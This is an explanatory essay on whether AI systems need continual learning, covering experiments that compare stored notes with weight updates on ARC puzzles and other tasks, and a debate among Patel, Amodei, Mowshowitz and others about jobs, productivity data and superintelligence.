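Ordinary agent software did much worse than the program library. GLM wrote down a rule in words for each of the 25 puzzles, but the software displayed only six notes at the start of each session and chose them before receiving the puzzle. When a puzzle with a saved rule returned, the right note appeared only 40 of 154 times. The notes were good, and GLM used 10.6% of its budget when the right one appeared, compared with 23.7% when it didn't.

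Expert guidance fixed most of this. It told the model to write a program for each rule, test it, save it in a folder and look there first when the rule returned. GLM's saving on returning puzzles rose to 74%. With the same guidance, Qwen's saving was only 3% with its own notes, and it did better with notes that GLM had written. In the last 50 grids of that run, Qwen opened a saved program 30 times. The program would have given the right answer in 27 of those cases, but Qwen solved only 17.

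Qwen might have failed to transfer anything to unseen puzzles only because it didn't read GLM's notes. To rule this out, Lenton and colleagues put all 71 of GLM's saved files, about 89,000 tokens, into Qwen's prompt. Qwen's saving on returning puzzles jumped to 64%, matching the version with updated weights. On unseen puzzles it saved 2%, which could be chance. A letter from GLM with its best general advice for future puzzles didn't help with unseen ones either.

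These results are good evidence that the files contained answers to old puzzles and little that Qwen could use on new ones. They don't rule out that other notes could do better. The puzzles share many basic operations, such as shifting an object or filling cells, so a set of reusable functions might help with rules the system hasn't seen before. The researchers told GLM to build such a set, but 21 of its 25 programs were just a single call to a function that held the whole solution, and only one function was used in more than one program.

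GLM then received 131 ready-made functions from which the familiar rules were built. It used them on fewer than a tenth of the grids and saved no points. The possible savings were also limited, because without memory GLM spent an average of 2.60 points on each unseen puzzle, and 1.86 of those went on demonstrations, which it needs to work out the rule.

GLM's own notes saved about 8% on unseen puzzles. This small effect looks real because it held up in dozens of repeats of the test.

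### Training on a stronger model's moves

For the weight updates, Lenton and colleagues used a method called DAgger. Qwen plays the puzzles, and at each step GLM, with a page of expert playing rules in its prompt, writes the reply it would have given. Training adjusts an adapter to make Qwen more likely to reply the same way. Qwen's own prompt never includes the rules. As in the self-distillation experiments, the student trains on situations it reaches itself, but here the teacher is a different and much better model.

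The trained Qwen saved 57% on returning puzzles and 29% on unseen ones. No other version of Qwen in the table saved a measurable amount on unseen puzzles.

Some of the 29% came from learning to operate the agent software. Before training, Qwen abandoned about two thirds of the test grids because it couldn't write its next move in a readable form. It solved 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles with the software and 31 in a simpler set-up without it, so the software was lowering its score. Showing the expert rules to the untrained Qwen raised its score with the software to between 22 and 33. After training it solved 47 to 52, well above all of these figures, so it probably also became better at the puzzles themselves. Lenton and colleagues say it learned "something fundamental about ARC itself", but the results don't justify a claim that strong, because Qwen may just have learned good working habits,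 such as testing a program on the demonstrations before submitting an answer.

GLM supplied 21,047 replies for training, reasoning included. They came to 21.3 million tokens, 162 times as much text as Qwen's context window could hold, while the notes in the full-prompt test took up 89,000 tokens. GLM was the teacher in both cases, but the notes mostly recorded finished solutions, while the training replies showed Qwen how to reason at each point where it had to make a move. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the same lesson is better stored in notes or in weights, but it does show that weights have the practical advantage of absorbing far more teaching than fits in a prompt.

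Two other ways of training the weights didn't work reliably. Reinforcement learning with no teacher, using only Qwen's own results, stalled after a few early wins. In self-distillation with GLM's moves as the extra information, Qwen often treated a move it had been shown as one it had already made, and it ended up playing worse than before.

Pooling the experience of two users, who each brought 25 different rules and shared one set of trained weights, raised the saving on unseen puzzles from 29% to 40%. With four users it was 39%. More users brought more variety but also more training data, so it's unclear from this experiment which of the two helped. Lenton and colleagues didn't test notes with several users.

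### New subjects, changed facts and noisy trends

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares a wider range of methods on an older model, Qwen3-8B. In its main protocol, a system trains in several stages in a fixed order. Between stages it may change anything, including its prompt, its weights or a small added memory. Within each experiment, every method gets the same amount of computation per stage. After every stage, the researchers test the system on material from all stages, past and future, to measure backward and forward transfer.

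They tested eight methods, two of which leave the weights unchanged. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the system's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, and ACE is the playbook method that Asawa and colleagues also tested. The other six are supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, two kinds of self-distillation or preference training, and two methods that compress information into small parts of the network.

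The model moved from using software tools to answering financial questions and then to biology. GEPA learned fast, raising the finance score by almost 40%, but it had lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. This is a weakness of GEPA, though not necessarily of notes. GEPA kept a single set of instructions and rewrote it for each subject. A system that stored its finance instructions separately could have reused them. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues' agent did better when it applied each instruction only to the kind of bug that had produced it.

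The prompt methods did better on changed Wikipedia facts. GEPA scored highest on the new facts, at 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The process that chose GEPA's instructions tested them only on changed facts, so it didn't penalize instructions that lowered scores on the rest. GRPO learned fewer of the new facts than GEPA but was the best of the weight-updating methods at adding them without losing old ones.

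The prompt methods did badly at learning a general pattern from noisy evidence. In the share-price test from the previous section, GEPA filled its instructions with generic advice on financial analysis, and its accuracy on future years fell. ACE fitted past years better but also failed on future ones. The modified self-distillation method reached about 62% on future years, compared with roughly 50% before training. But changing the weights did not always help. Accuracy also fell with GRPO and stayed near chance with ordinary fine-tuning.

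In the last test, a system had to complete a chain of actions in a simulated Gmail account, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful examples raised the 8-billion-weight model's success from zero to 40.0%. These figures can't show which method is better, because the models differ in size and only the smaller one learned from a stronger agent. Both gains shrank on longer chains, and the fine-tuned model completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

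The paper concludes that the answer to the question in its title depends on what changes. A method that protects old knowledge helps when new subjects arrive but makes it harder to update when facts change, and one that learns quickly from each score does badly when the scores are mostly luck. The paper doesn't claim to rank the methods in general, and it couldn't, because it covers only one small model and four kinds of test.

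### Reconciling the results

How much stored text helped depended largely on whether it contained something the next task needed. A transcript of one xarray repair shows where the relevant code is, which is useful for the next bug because it is in the same library. A saved program can solve the same puzzle when it returns, but it contains nothing about the rule of an unseen puzzle. Similarly, instructions for financial questions don't cover biology.

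Weight updates depended more on the quality of the teaching. Mirtaheri and colleagues' model improved without a teacher, but it made 32 attempts at every task. Lenton and colleagues used the same model, but it played each grid only once, and unaided reinforcement learning failed. It improved greatly on unseen puzzles when it had thousands of replies from a stronger model. An employee seldom gets either 32 attempts at a task or an expert who comments on every move.

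The evidence suggests that notes are better at helping with recurring work than at building general skill. It doesn't show that notes beat weight updates at recurring work, since Qwen did about equally well on returning puzzles with all of GLM's files in its prompt and with updated weights. "General skill" also overstates what the trained Qwen gained, because the unseen tasks were more puzzles of the same sort. Continual-ARC doesn't test whether training damages unrelated abilities, the main drawback of weight updates discussed in the previous section. Mirtaheri and colleagues checked this only in a limited way, by trying a few trained adapters in the other three environments, with mixed results. The main result on unseen puzzles comes from one small model and one series of abstract puzzles.

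The conclusion might not hold for stronger models, which could write better notes or use them better. GLM gained far more from guided notes than Qwen did, and its 8% saving on unseen puzzles is already an exception. Lenton and colleagues also cite earlier work in which notes about general concepts, drawn from solved ARC puzzles, improved a language model's score. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that transcripts from the other three environments helped the model fix more bugs in xarray, although transcripts from elsewhere made it worse at the simulated apps.

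A developer could also train a model in advance to learn from stored examples. In *Continual Learning Without Continual Training*, Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026) did this with an image classifier and then froze its weights. In one experiment, the classifier had to recognise handwritten digits, which its advance training had not included. They report competitive results overall. The classifier still needs labelled examples of each new class, so this does not yet show that notes can improve performance on a kind of task they don't cover.

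The advantage of weight updates could also be smaller than it looks. If Qwen improved mostly because it learned to use the agent software, the same training would do little for a leading model that already uses it well. A fairer test would give a leading model the same lessons both as notes and as weight updates, over several series of realistic tasks, then measure how well it handles unseen tasks and how well it keeps its older abilities. If the notes did as well as the weight updates on the unseen tasks, the conclusion would be wrong.

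## Does an ordinary job require continual learning?

Almost every new employee has to learn things that only the employer can teach, such as which customers to call back first, and an AI system doing the same job would have to learn them too. Nearly every job therefore requires continual learning under the functional definition, and a file of notes can supply it. People disagree about the stronger claim that a model with fixed weights can't do an existing job over months about as well as a competent employee, however good its notes are.

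Patel restated this claim in August 2026 in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. He doesn't think AI systems can do whole jobs as well as people "if they're forced to just write Markdown files from session to session" (Markdown is a plain-text format that agents often use for notes). He repeats the saxophone example, this time with an infinite queue of students. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agrees that continual learning is a major bottleneck, according to Transformer. *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, also argues that models will probably need continual learning to be truly useful economically. But it presents very long contexts as one way to provide continual learning, so it only partly supports Patel.

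### The case that fixed weights are enough

The opposing case has three premises. First, workers in the same occupation share most of their skills, so a developer can train those skills into a model once. Second, the model can read or write down whatever is specific to one employer. Third, new models arrive before the notes become unmanageable. Several people have defended parts of this argument, though none in quite this form.

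Anthropic's staff have been the most eager defenders of the premise about shared skills. Patel's June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast quotes the researcher Trenton Bricken, who said that white-collar work would be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled completely, because data on the tasks involved is valuable and fairly easy to collect. Bricken credited part of the point to his colleague Sholto Douglas.

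Amodei added on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that developers needn't train every skill separately. OpenAI trained GPT-1, as he remembers it, on fan fiction, and the model generalised poorly to other kinds of text. GPT-2 did much better after training on a broad sample of the internet. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise better too as developers extend it from maths contests to many kinds of work. Models' knowledge of samurai, baseball and electronic filters already exceeds his, and he thinks such breadth might be enough to make them better at everything.

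Amodei uses software as his example of knowledge specific to one employer. A new engineer may take six months to understand a company's code, whereas Claude reads the code into its context. He says unfamiliarity with the company is not one of the main complaints he hears about Claude Code. He expects in-context learning, combined with broad training, to be enough to generate trillions of dollars in revenue.

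Mowshowitz argues more generally in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that the owner of a frozen model can have it retry a task from the same starting state as many times as necessary. Each time, the model can have better notes, new software tools and other copies to help with parts of the task. He guesses that about ten tricks together would deal with most of Patel's complaints.

The premise about new models is the weakest, because a new general model usually contains no more information about a particular firm than the old one did. Amodei speaks of model launches every few months, and Mowshowitz suggests retraining the whole system periodically, but the firm's notes keep growing from one release to the next. A full record of an employee's first six months would exceed a million-token context window. A new model helps only if it handles a long file better or requires less help to begin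 with.

Patel's experience suggests that newer models need less help. In June 2025 he rated models 5 out of 10 on simple editorial tasks, such as picking clips from a transcript. By February 2026 he rated them perhaps 7 out of 10 at picking clips. These are one person's offhand scores, but the improvement probably came from better models, since he still complained that he had no way to help a model get better at the job over time.

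### Where Patel's objections apply

Patel uses the example of video editors to challenge the premise that a model can read or write down what it needs. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he writes that his human editors improved by noticing many small things for themselves, and nobody had to design a training exercise for each part of their work. When he wrote the essay, he had spent over a hundred hours trying to build language-model tools for his podcast, and he still hired people for the same tasks.

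Amodei replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast that once an AI editor could operate a computer reliably, it could look at earlier interviews, read viewers' comments on them, go through the edit history, and question Patel and his staff. He had a hunch, at about 50/50 odds, that this would be possible within one to three years.

An archive like this would probably teach a model a lot, since past edits contain many decisions that nobody has put into words. But it might not show that the editor cut a joke because the guest asked, or that Patel regretted a cut a week later. One could test this by giving a model six months of drafts, corrections and finished episodes, then asking Patel to compare its next edit with his human editor's without knowing which was which. The test would be fairly inexpensive, and more informative than further argument about the saxophone analogy.

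Mowshowitz thinks people underestimate how much employers invest in human workers. American doctors go through university, four years of medical school and four years of residency, and many other employees lose their employers money for years. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he accepts Claude's estimate that people spend one hour learning for every two hours they work, and do slightly less than half of that learning on the job. At this rate, someone who worked 1,000 hours in six months would spend a little under 250 hours learning on the job. Patel's hundred hours, spread over several tools, may not have been enough.

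The doctors are a poor example, because medical school teaches what all doctors need to know, and a developer could train a model in that once. The hundred hours were also Patel's own work, whereas an employee does most of her learning herself. An assistant that improves only when its manager works to improve it is less worth having, even if it ends up equally good.

Patel recounts a dinner conversation to dispute the premise that a developer can train the necessary skills once. A biologist said that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel objects that the training would have to fit the way her laboratory prepares its slides, and that the laboratory's next small task would need another training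 run.

This is an argument about cost. Suppose a training run costs $C$, each laboratory spends $h$ hours a year on the task at an hourly wage of $w$, and $n$ laboratories can use the result. The run pays for itself within a year if

$$C < n\,h\,w$$

As a hypothetical example, a $20,000 run that saves one laboratory 50 hours a year at $60 an hour saves $3,000 a year and takes almost seven years to pay off. If ten laboratories prepared their slides the same way, it would pay off in eight months. The problem hardly arises with a human assistant, because the biologist can show her a few examples and return to other work.

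Patel is surely right that nobody will set up a training run by hand for every small task in every laboratory. But training could take much less human work if AI set up the runs. Greenblatt suggests, in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, that a training loop run by the AI could probably handle Patel's podcasting tasks. Patel had considered a version in which the model invents its own practice problems, and thought it sounded really hard. The model might not need a training run at all. Macrophages are harder to recognise than the digits that the previous section's frozen classifier learned, but the biologist could put twenty labelled dots into a leading model's context and find out in an afternoon how well it does.

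Patel's point about small daily judgements is harder to answer. He writes that a worker does a hundred things every day that require judgement and context learned on the job, and that these tasks differ between people and even from one day to the next. If so, no fixed set of trained skills could cover a job, and many notes would take more time to write than they saved.

But experience wouldn't help a person either if tomorrow's judgements had nothing in common with today's. People cope with new situations partly through general competence, which a model can have on its first day, and partly by knowing things that stay the same, such as which colleague is touchy about deadlines. Only the second has to be learned on the job, and Patel doesn't estimate how much of the work depends on it. That share matters because, in the experiments described earlier, notes helped much more with returning tasks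 than with unseen ones.

In June 2025, Patel estimated that less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away if AI progress stopped at that point. A loss near 25% would still be enormous. Nobody can check the estimate, because progress didn't stop. Greenblatt also doubted that massive white-collar automation would come without further progress.

Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as humans do, and Mowshowitz was inclined to bet on an earlier date. But Patel also gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing receipts and emailing people for invoices, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. He therefore forecast that AI would be able to do a week-long project from a manager's job about four years before it could learn on the job as people do.

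The AI researcher Nathan Lambert objects to using human learning as the standard. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he writes that language-model systems will certainly learn continually, but not in the way people do. He compares the industry's task to getting from the Wright brothers' aircraft to the 737 without trying to build a bird. He also argues that companies may prefer AI that assists workers to AI that replaces them. He may well be right about that, but an AI that takes over an editor's job still needs the editor's knowledge, however it gets it. Lambert expected that, with more powerful models, memory features would start to seem magical within 18 months. That period isn't quite over, but Asawa and colleagues' results fall well short of that so far.

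### Coding and its written memory

Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that hardly anyone would blame coding agents' remaining limits on a lack of on-the-job learning. Patel replied that coding is a special case, because the codebase serves as a memory outside the model and few other jobs have anything like it. Amodei thought this conceded his point, because if a model can get everything it needs by reading the code, it has learned in its context what a new engineer takes six months to learn.

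Amodei's example shows that a model can sometimes read what an employee would have to learn, but Patel has a good reason to doubt that this extends to other work. Code is an unusually good record to learn from. Anyone who changes the program also changes the record, so it can't go out of date the way a staff handbook does. Programmers often note why they made a change, and an agent that has misunderstood something may find out within seconds when a test fails.

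Patel mentions another sign of this in his August 2026 essay. He can start a project with Codex and finish it with Claude Code. A firm that replaced all its engineers halfway through a project would have much more trouble. Switching tools would be harder if Codex had built up valuable private knowledge of the project, so most of what these tools use must already be in the files.

Even so, experience helps with code. Asawa complains, on a page from the company Snorkel AI, that agents explore the same codebase again in every session, whereas a person has a rough mental map after one or two tasks. Exploring again takes time and money, and the lack of experience may also make agents less likely to succeed. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, transcripts of earlier work more than doubled a small model's success at fixing bugs in the xarray library, although the model could read the library's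 code with or without them.

Writing code is also only part of a programmer's job. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides software work into three layers in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Programmers decide what to build, write and debug it, and then deliver it, which includes testing, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to answer for it. He says that AI is speeding up only the writing and debugging, which were perhaps a third of the work. If a third of a job becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

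$$\frac{1}{\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3s}}$$

If writing code is a third of a programmer's job, then even eliminating the time it takes would make the programmer only 1.5 times as fast overall. Amodei estimated in February that coding models gave an overall speed-up of perhaps 15–20%, up from 5% six months earlier. On the same assumption, that corresponds to writing code about 1.6 to 2 times as fast. The time spent on other work would help to explain why the overall gain is so modest even though some Anthropic engineers have stopped writing code altogether.

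Much of the local knowledge is probably in those other two thirds. To decide what to build, a programmer has to know what customers want, which they may have mentioned only in a meeting. Patel's exception may therefore apply only to the third of the job that consists of working with text files.

### Weaknesses other than learning

In his comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Greenblatt guessed that something other than a lack of learning was the main limit on models in most useful tasks. In June 2025, AI working alone on software couldn't match what a person could do in three hours, usually because it was a bad agent or was confused. Three hours is too short for much on-the-job learning, so a lack of it can't be the main explanation. Greenblatt thought that companies had put little effort into learning from deployment because they could get easier improvements elsewhere. He allowed that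 learning could be what limited models on Patel's podcasting tasks.

This reply gets weaker as models improve. They are considerably better agents than they were in mid-2025, and once they no longer fail through confusion, lack of experience may be what limits them next.

Reliability is another weakness. Narayanan's group tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. According to AI as Normal Technology, accuracy rose dramatically, but the models gained only five or ten percentage points on the group's measures of reliability. An agent with 70% accuracy might do the same 70% of its tasks correctly every time, so a firm could assign it only those. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, and would then complete ten in a row without a mistake less than 3% of the time ($0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$).

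Notes should help more with an agent that fails in the same places each time, because someone can write down the remedy. An agent that fails at random can already do the task, but not reliably. In people, practice reduces random mistakes too, so reliability and learning aren't entirely separate.

### A trial with programmers

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has revisited its trial from the first half of 2025 (METR 2026). In the trial, experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Patel raised this result in his interview with Amodei, but Patel described it as a measure of how much code developers got into their projects, when it measured how long their tasks took.

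METR didn't test whether the slowdown happened because the AI lacked the developers' experience with their projects. It compared developers working with and without AI, but testing that explanation would have required comparing AI with and without such experience.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, which covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. If the change among the returning developers is real, it somewhat weakens Patel's argument, because the same people went from losing time to saving it with newer tools whose underlying models still had fixed weights.

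But both intervals include zero effect, and METR considers the new data unreliable. It had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured.

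### Output, adoption and revenue in 2026

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the value question was worded. The gain in value was probably smaller partly because people use AI to quickly do tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing, such as building a dashboard for their data.

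There are good reasons to discount these figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. Looking back, the median respondent thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, midway through the trial that found a slowdown. Developers in that trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. Seven survey respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

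Even if the answers were accurate, they would describe a person working with AI. The person remembers last month's decisions, notices when the agent repeats an old mistake, and tells it what the customer meant. The AI benefits from the person's years of learning on the job without doing any itself. So a programmer could become twice as productive with an agent that couldn't do her job alone for a week.

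Coding agents have spread quickly. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, and the average respondent had been using coding agents for seven months. In February, METR put Claude Code's share of all changes submitted on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, at about 4%. But people adopt a tool if it's useful from the start, whether or not it improves over time.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked Amodei why all this productivity had produced no visible "renaissance of software". Amodei answered that Anthropic can't fool itself, because it sees the results every few months when it launches a model. But its competitors were also launching models, and Patel pointed out that the leading companies kept changing places. New models are output, but they don't show how much of the work AI did, or whether AI that learned on the job would have done more.

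AI companies' revenue has grown faster than almost anything else in the economy. Amodei says Anthropic's rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025, then by a few billion more in January 2026 alone. Patel instead compares this revenue with the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year. In December 2025 he put the gap at four orders of magnitude and attributed it to models being much less capable than people. The gap is vast but somewhat smaller than that, since Anthropic's revenue alone, about $10 billion, is a thousandth of $10 trillion and a three-thousandth of $30 trillion.

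Models' inability to learn may not explain the gap, because slow institutions or unreliable models would also keep revenue low. Patel dismisses talk of slow adoption as "cope". He argues that skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly and that AI workers ought to be even easier to take on, because they could read a firm's messages in minutes and the firm would have to vet a model only once. Amodei says that in practice adoption involves legal reviews, security checks, and executives who have to explain to people two levels below them how 3,000 developers will start using the product. Narayanan expects the slowest changes to take decades, just as factories took 40 years to reorganise around electricity.

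High revenue wouldn't settle the argument either. By 2030, Patel expects AI companies to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars and to have made significant progress on continual learning, but not to have automated all knowledge work. So revenue could grow many times over and still fit his view. If it reached the trillions while models still had fixed weights, as Amodei thinks it could, that would be strong evidence against Patel's view.

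A better measure would be how often people have to step in. Suppose a firm gave one frozen model the same job for six months. If staff corrected it much less in the sixth month than in the first, its notes would be doing what Patel says they can't. If they corrected it just as often, while a new employee needed less and less help, he would have a strong case. The firm would have to keep the same model throughout, because a new release could reduce the corrections by itself. There is little public evidence of this kind. Amodei's engineers who write no code still tell Claude what to do. METR asked its survey respondents how they review agents' work, but didn't analyse the answers in its report.

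### Which jobs need it most

How far a job depends on continual learning is largely determined by four things. If many employers share the knowledge it requires, a developer can train a model on it once. If someone has written the knowledge down, a model can read it. If the knowledge is stable, the system's notes need fewer corrections. And if people can check the work quickly, the system can soon find out which of its notes are wrong. The entries in this table are rough judgements, and no one has measured them.

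| Job | Shared with other employers | Written down | Stable | Quickly checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | General skills, but not the policies | Mostly | Until a policy changes | Often the same day |
| Programmer | Mostly | The code, but fewer of the reasons | No, but the code stays current | Bugs often, poor designs rarely |
| Video editor | The craft, but not the taste | Little, though past edits survive | Fairly | By the employer, but not by the audience |
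| General manager | Partly | Accounts and contracts, but few relationships | No | Rarely |

The support agent's job looks like the easiest case for a frozen model. A more capable model with fixed weights and good notes could plausibly do it, and nothing in the evidence suggests that its weights would have to change. In Tablan and colleagues' simulated bank, Claude Sonnet 5 failed most of its attempts, even though it could search every policy it needed. Notes based on corrections clearly helped, and most of the remaining failures may be of the kind that Greenblatt describes, in which the model has the right information but fails to use it.

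Whether a programmer's job requires continual learning depends a lot on the employer. An agent can already do much of the coding at a firm that tests its software thoroughly and records the reasons for its decisions. If only two senior engineers know those reasons, the agent would be at a serious disadvantage. So would a new hire, but they could learn a good deal by talking to colleagues. To give the agent the same chance, the firm would have to write more down, which it might find worthwhile once it had an agent to read it.

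The video editor is Patel's best example. Video editors share a common craft, but Patel's taste is his own, and he probably couldn't write most of it down. Old edits might convey it, though no one has shown that they convey enough. Audience feedback is noisy, since an episode may do well simply because the guest is famous. That noise would also be a problem for a model that updated its weights, as it was in the share-price test described earlier. A human editor deals with it by asking Patel what he thought, and an AI editor could do the same, provided it kept his answers and understood how widely each one applied.

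Some of a general manager's work, such as preparing taxes, suits a frozen model very well, because businesses share the same tax rules and most of the receipts are in somebody's email. Mowshowitz argues in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that one can split a tax return into small pieces and check each of them. He adds that the human standard is lower than people imagine, citing a prestigious accounting firm that once left the city tax off his return.

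The rest of the job is the hardest case for a model that relies on notes. A manager knows which supplier will extend a deadline, and suspects that a quiet employee is about to resign. Few managers write such things down, sometimes with good reason. The knowledge goes out of date whenever someone leaves, and the results of a decision may take a year to appear, by which time other things have affected them too. But slow feedback also makes it hard for people to learn. Companies regularly hire managers from outside and expect them to be useful within months, so even in this job much of the competence must come from earlier experience elsewhere.

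## Does superintelligence require continual learning?

A company can hire an experienced manager from outside, but nobody has experience solving problems that are still unsolved. Whether a superintelligence must therefore keep learning after release depends partly on how one defines superintelligence.

### What a system can do and what it can learn

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made "superintelligence" the usual term, defines it in much the same way. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* summarises the forms he considers. A machine might think better than any person, think so fast that it invents general relativity within an hour, or be the equivalent of a team of Einsteins.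 According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, a large group of smaller intellects also qualifies if its overall performance across many fields far exceeds that of any current cognitive system.

These definitions are about performance. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects that they conflate learning with competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, although she can't yet do much, and an expert intelligent for what she can already do. Drexler imagines a drug that stops a brilliant scientist from forming long-term memories. She could still solve hard problems, and people would still recognise her intelligence. He adds that separating learning from competence is standard practice in AI.

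But learning is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that surpasses people at all such activities must be better than they are at mastering an unfamiliar science over five years, so on this reading even Good's definition requires a great deal of learning. Drexler answers that the learning needn't take place inside the system that does the work. He treats general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and points out that one system can develop a capability by building another system that has it. A frozen model that trained specialised models would meet this standard without changing, though most people would probably say that the whole arrangement had learned something.

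François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defined intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it knew to begin with, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. If one system learns to play a new game well in ten attempts and another with the same prior knowledge needs ten thousand, the first is more intelligent, even if they end up equally good. The definition doesn't require the learning to last, so a model that mastered every new game within one session and then forgot it could still count as extremely intelligent.

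Ilya Sutskever went further in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He argued that people started to talk about "general" AI because chess programs were so narrow, and that pretraining encouraged the idea because it improved models at nearly everything at once. By that standard, he said, "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a lot of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He compared a new superintelligence to an eager, brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little but could become a programmer or a doctor. He agreed with Patel that he meant a mind that can learn every job, rather than one that already knows how to do them all.

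Superintelligence does require continual learning on this definition, but only because Sutskever has made it part of the meaning. The definition is no reason to expect that frozen models will fail to cure diseases or prove theorems. Separately, Sutskever clarified two days after the first reports of the interview that current methods would keep producing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder (2025). His definition also has odd results. The 15-year-old would count as superintelligent on its first day in a hospital, before it could do anything useful there, while a frozen model that designed better drugs than any chemist would not.

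### How long a frozen superintelligence would last

Suppose a system that learns continually becomes better than the best humans at everything. If an engineer then copies its weights and notes and turns off learning in the copy, the copy can still do everything the original could do when it was copied. A commenter on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* makes a similar point, that if learning gives a system some ability, a frozen snapshot should be able to have that ability too. So if superintelligence means what a system can do at a given moment, it can't require any learning after that moment, though it required a lot of learning beforehand.

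The copy would not stay ahead forever, because people would go on discovering things, and in twenty years there might be whole sciences it had never encountered. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who wrote the post in March 2026, imagines a severe test of this kind, in which what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is sealed off for the equivalent of a hundred years. The country is a huge number of AI copies that each match or exceed a Nobel Prize winner. Byrnes thinks real geniuses would emerge with new fields of science and new schools of philosophy, and that language models with fixed weights would not, however long their context windows. But he allows that future models might reproduce what such a country could do in one minute.

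At an employee's rate of 20,000 words every working day, each genius would process about 500 million words in a century. For a system that learns only through context, that is hundreds of times what a million-token window can hold.

### Knowledge from after the training

A model trained until July can't contain the result of an experiment that someone runs in August. A superintelligence that has to use such results must get them after training, and to keep using them, it must store them somewhere. It therefore needs continual learning in the functional sense, but a shared file of results could supply that. To show that its weights have to change, one would also have to show that a model can't use new results well enough by reading about them.

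The argument for continual learning is even weaker when a system can generate the knowledge it needs itself. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Its weights stayed fixed during matches, yet it played far better than any person, even in positions it had never met. A system with fixed weights can therefore be superhuman at something difficult, but this may not extend to everything, because chess has known rules and a clear winner, which let DeepMind supply all the experience the program needed in advance.

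Mathematics comes closer to scientific discovery. A proof follows from assumptions that people already accept, so a frozen model could in principle find one in a single session and not need to remember it afterwards. One of Byrnes's commenters cited a newly published system as a sign that language models might even be able to teach themselves new concepts. That system used a program called Lean to check every step of the model's proofs. A proof that passes is correct as long as the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but Lean can't check whether the theorem is interesting or whether the proof contains an idea that others can use.

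The commenter conceded that the system probably hadn't come up with useful new concepts. Byrnes replied that people did mathematics long before they had such a checker. He also wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite their impressive achievements, had not produced useful new conceptual frames. He was judging the models of early 2026, and his argument would be weaker if mathematicians started to build on concepts introduced by a frozen model.

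To explain how frozen models manage as much as they do, Byrnes imagines someone who has read 2 billion lines of code, which would take about a hundred years without sleep. He thinks such a person could do an eight-hour programming task by recombining what they already knew, without learning anything new. Another commenter worried that ten years ago one could have used the same reasoning to show that no model would ever manage eight hours of expert work, since finding one's way around unfamiliar code involves some learning. This is a good objection, because recombination has turned out to cover much more than many people expected, and nobody has worked out what its limits are.

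Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that broad training before release and in-context learning afterwards "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses. He wasn't sure, but he expected them to deliver at least a large fraction of it. He also saw a good chance that within a year or two his company would have a single model that learns on the job. His view that the current methods may be enough is an informed hunch from someone whose company sells models with frozen weights, and no one has tested it on a science that a model has never encountered.

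### Tasks that come only once

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, suggests a different difficulty in a comment on Patel's December 2025 essay. He thinks a large group of AI copies could learn most jobs faster than people do, even if it needed a thousand times as much data. If 20,000 copies each collected data as fast as one person, the group would have enough in a twentieth of the time a person needs. But it couldn't learn to win a war this way, because it can't send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

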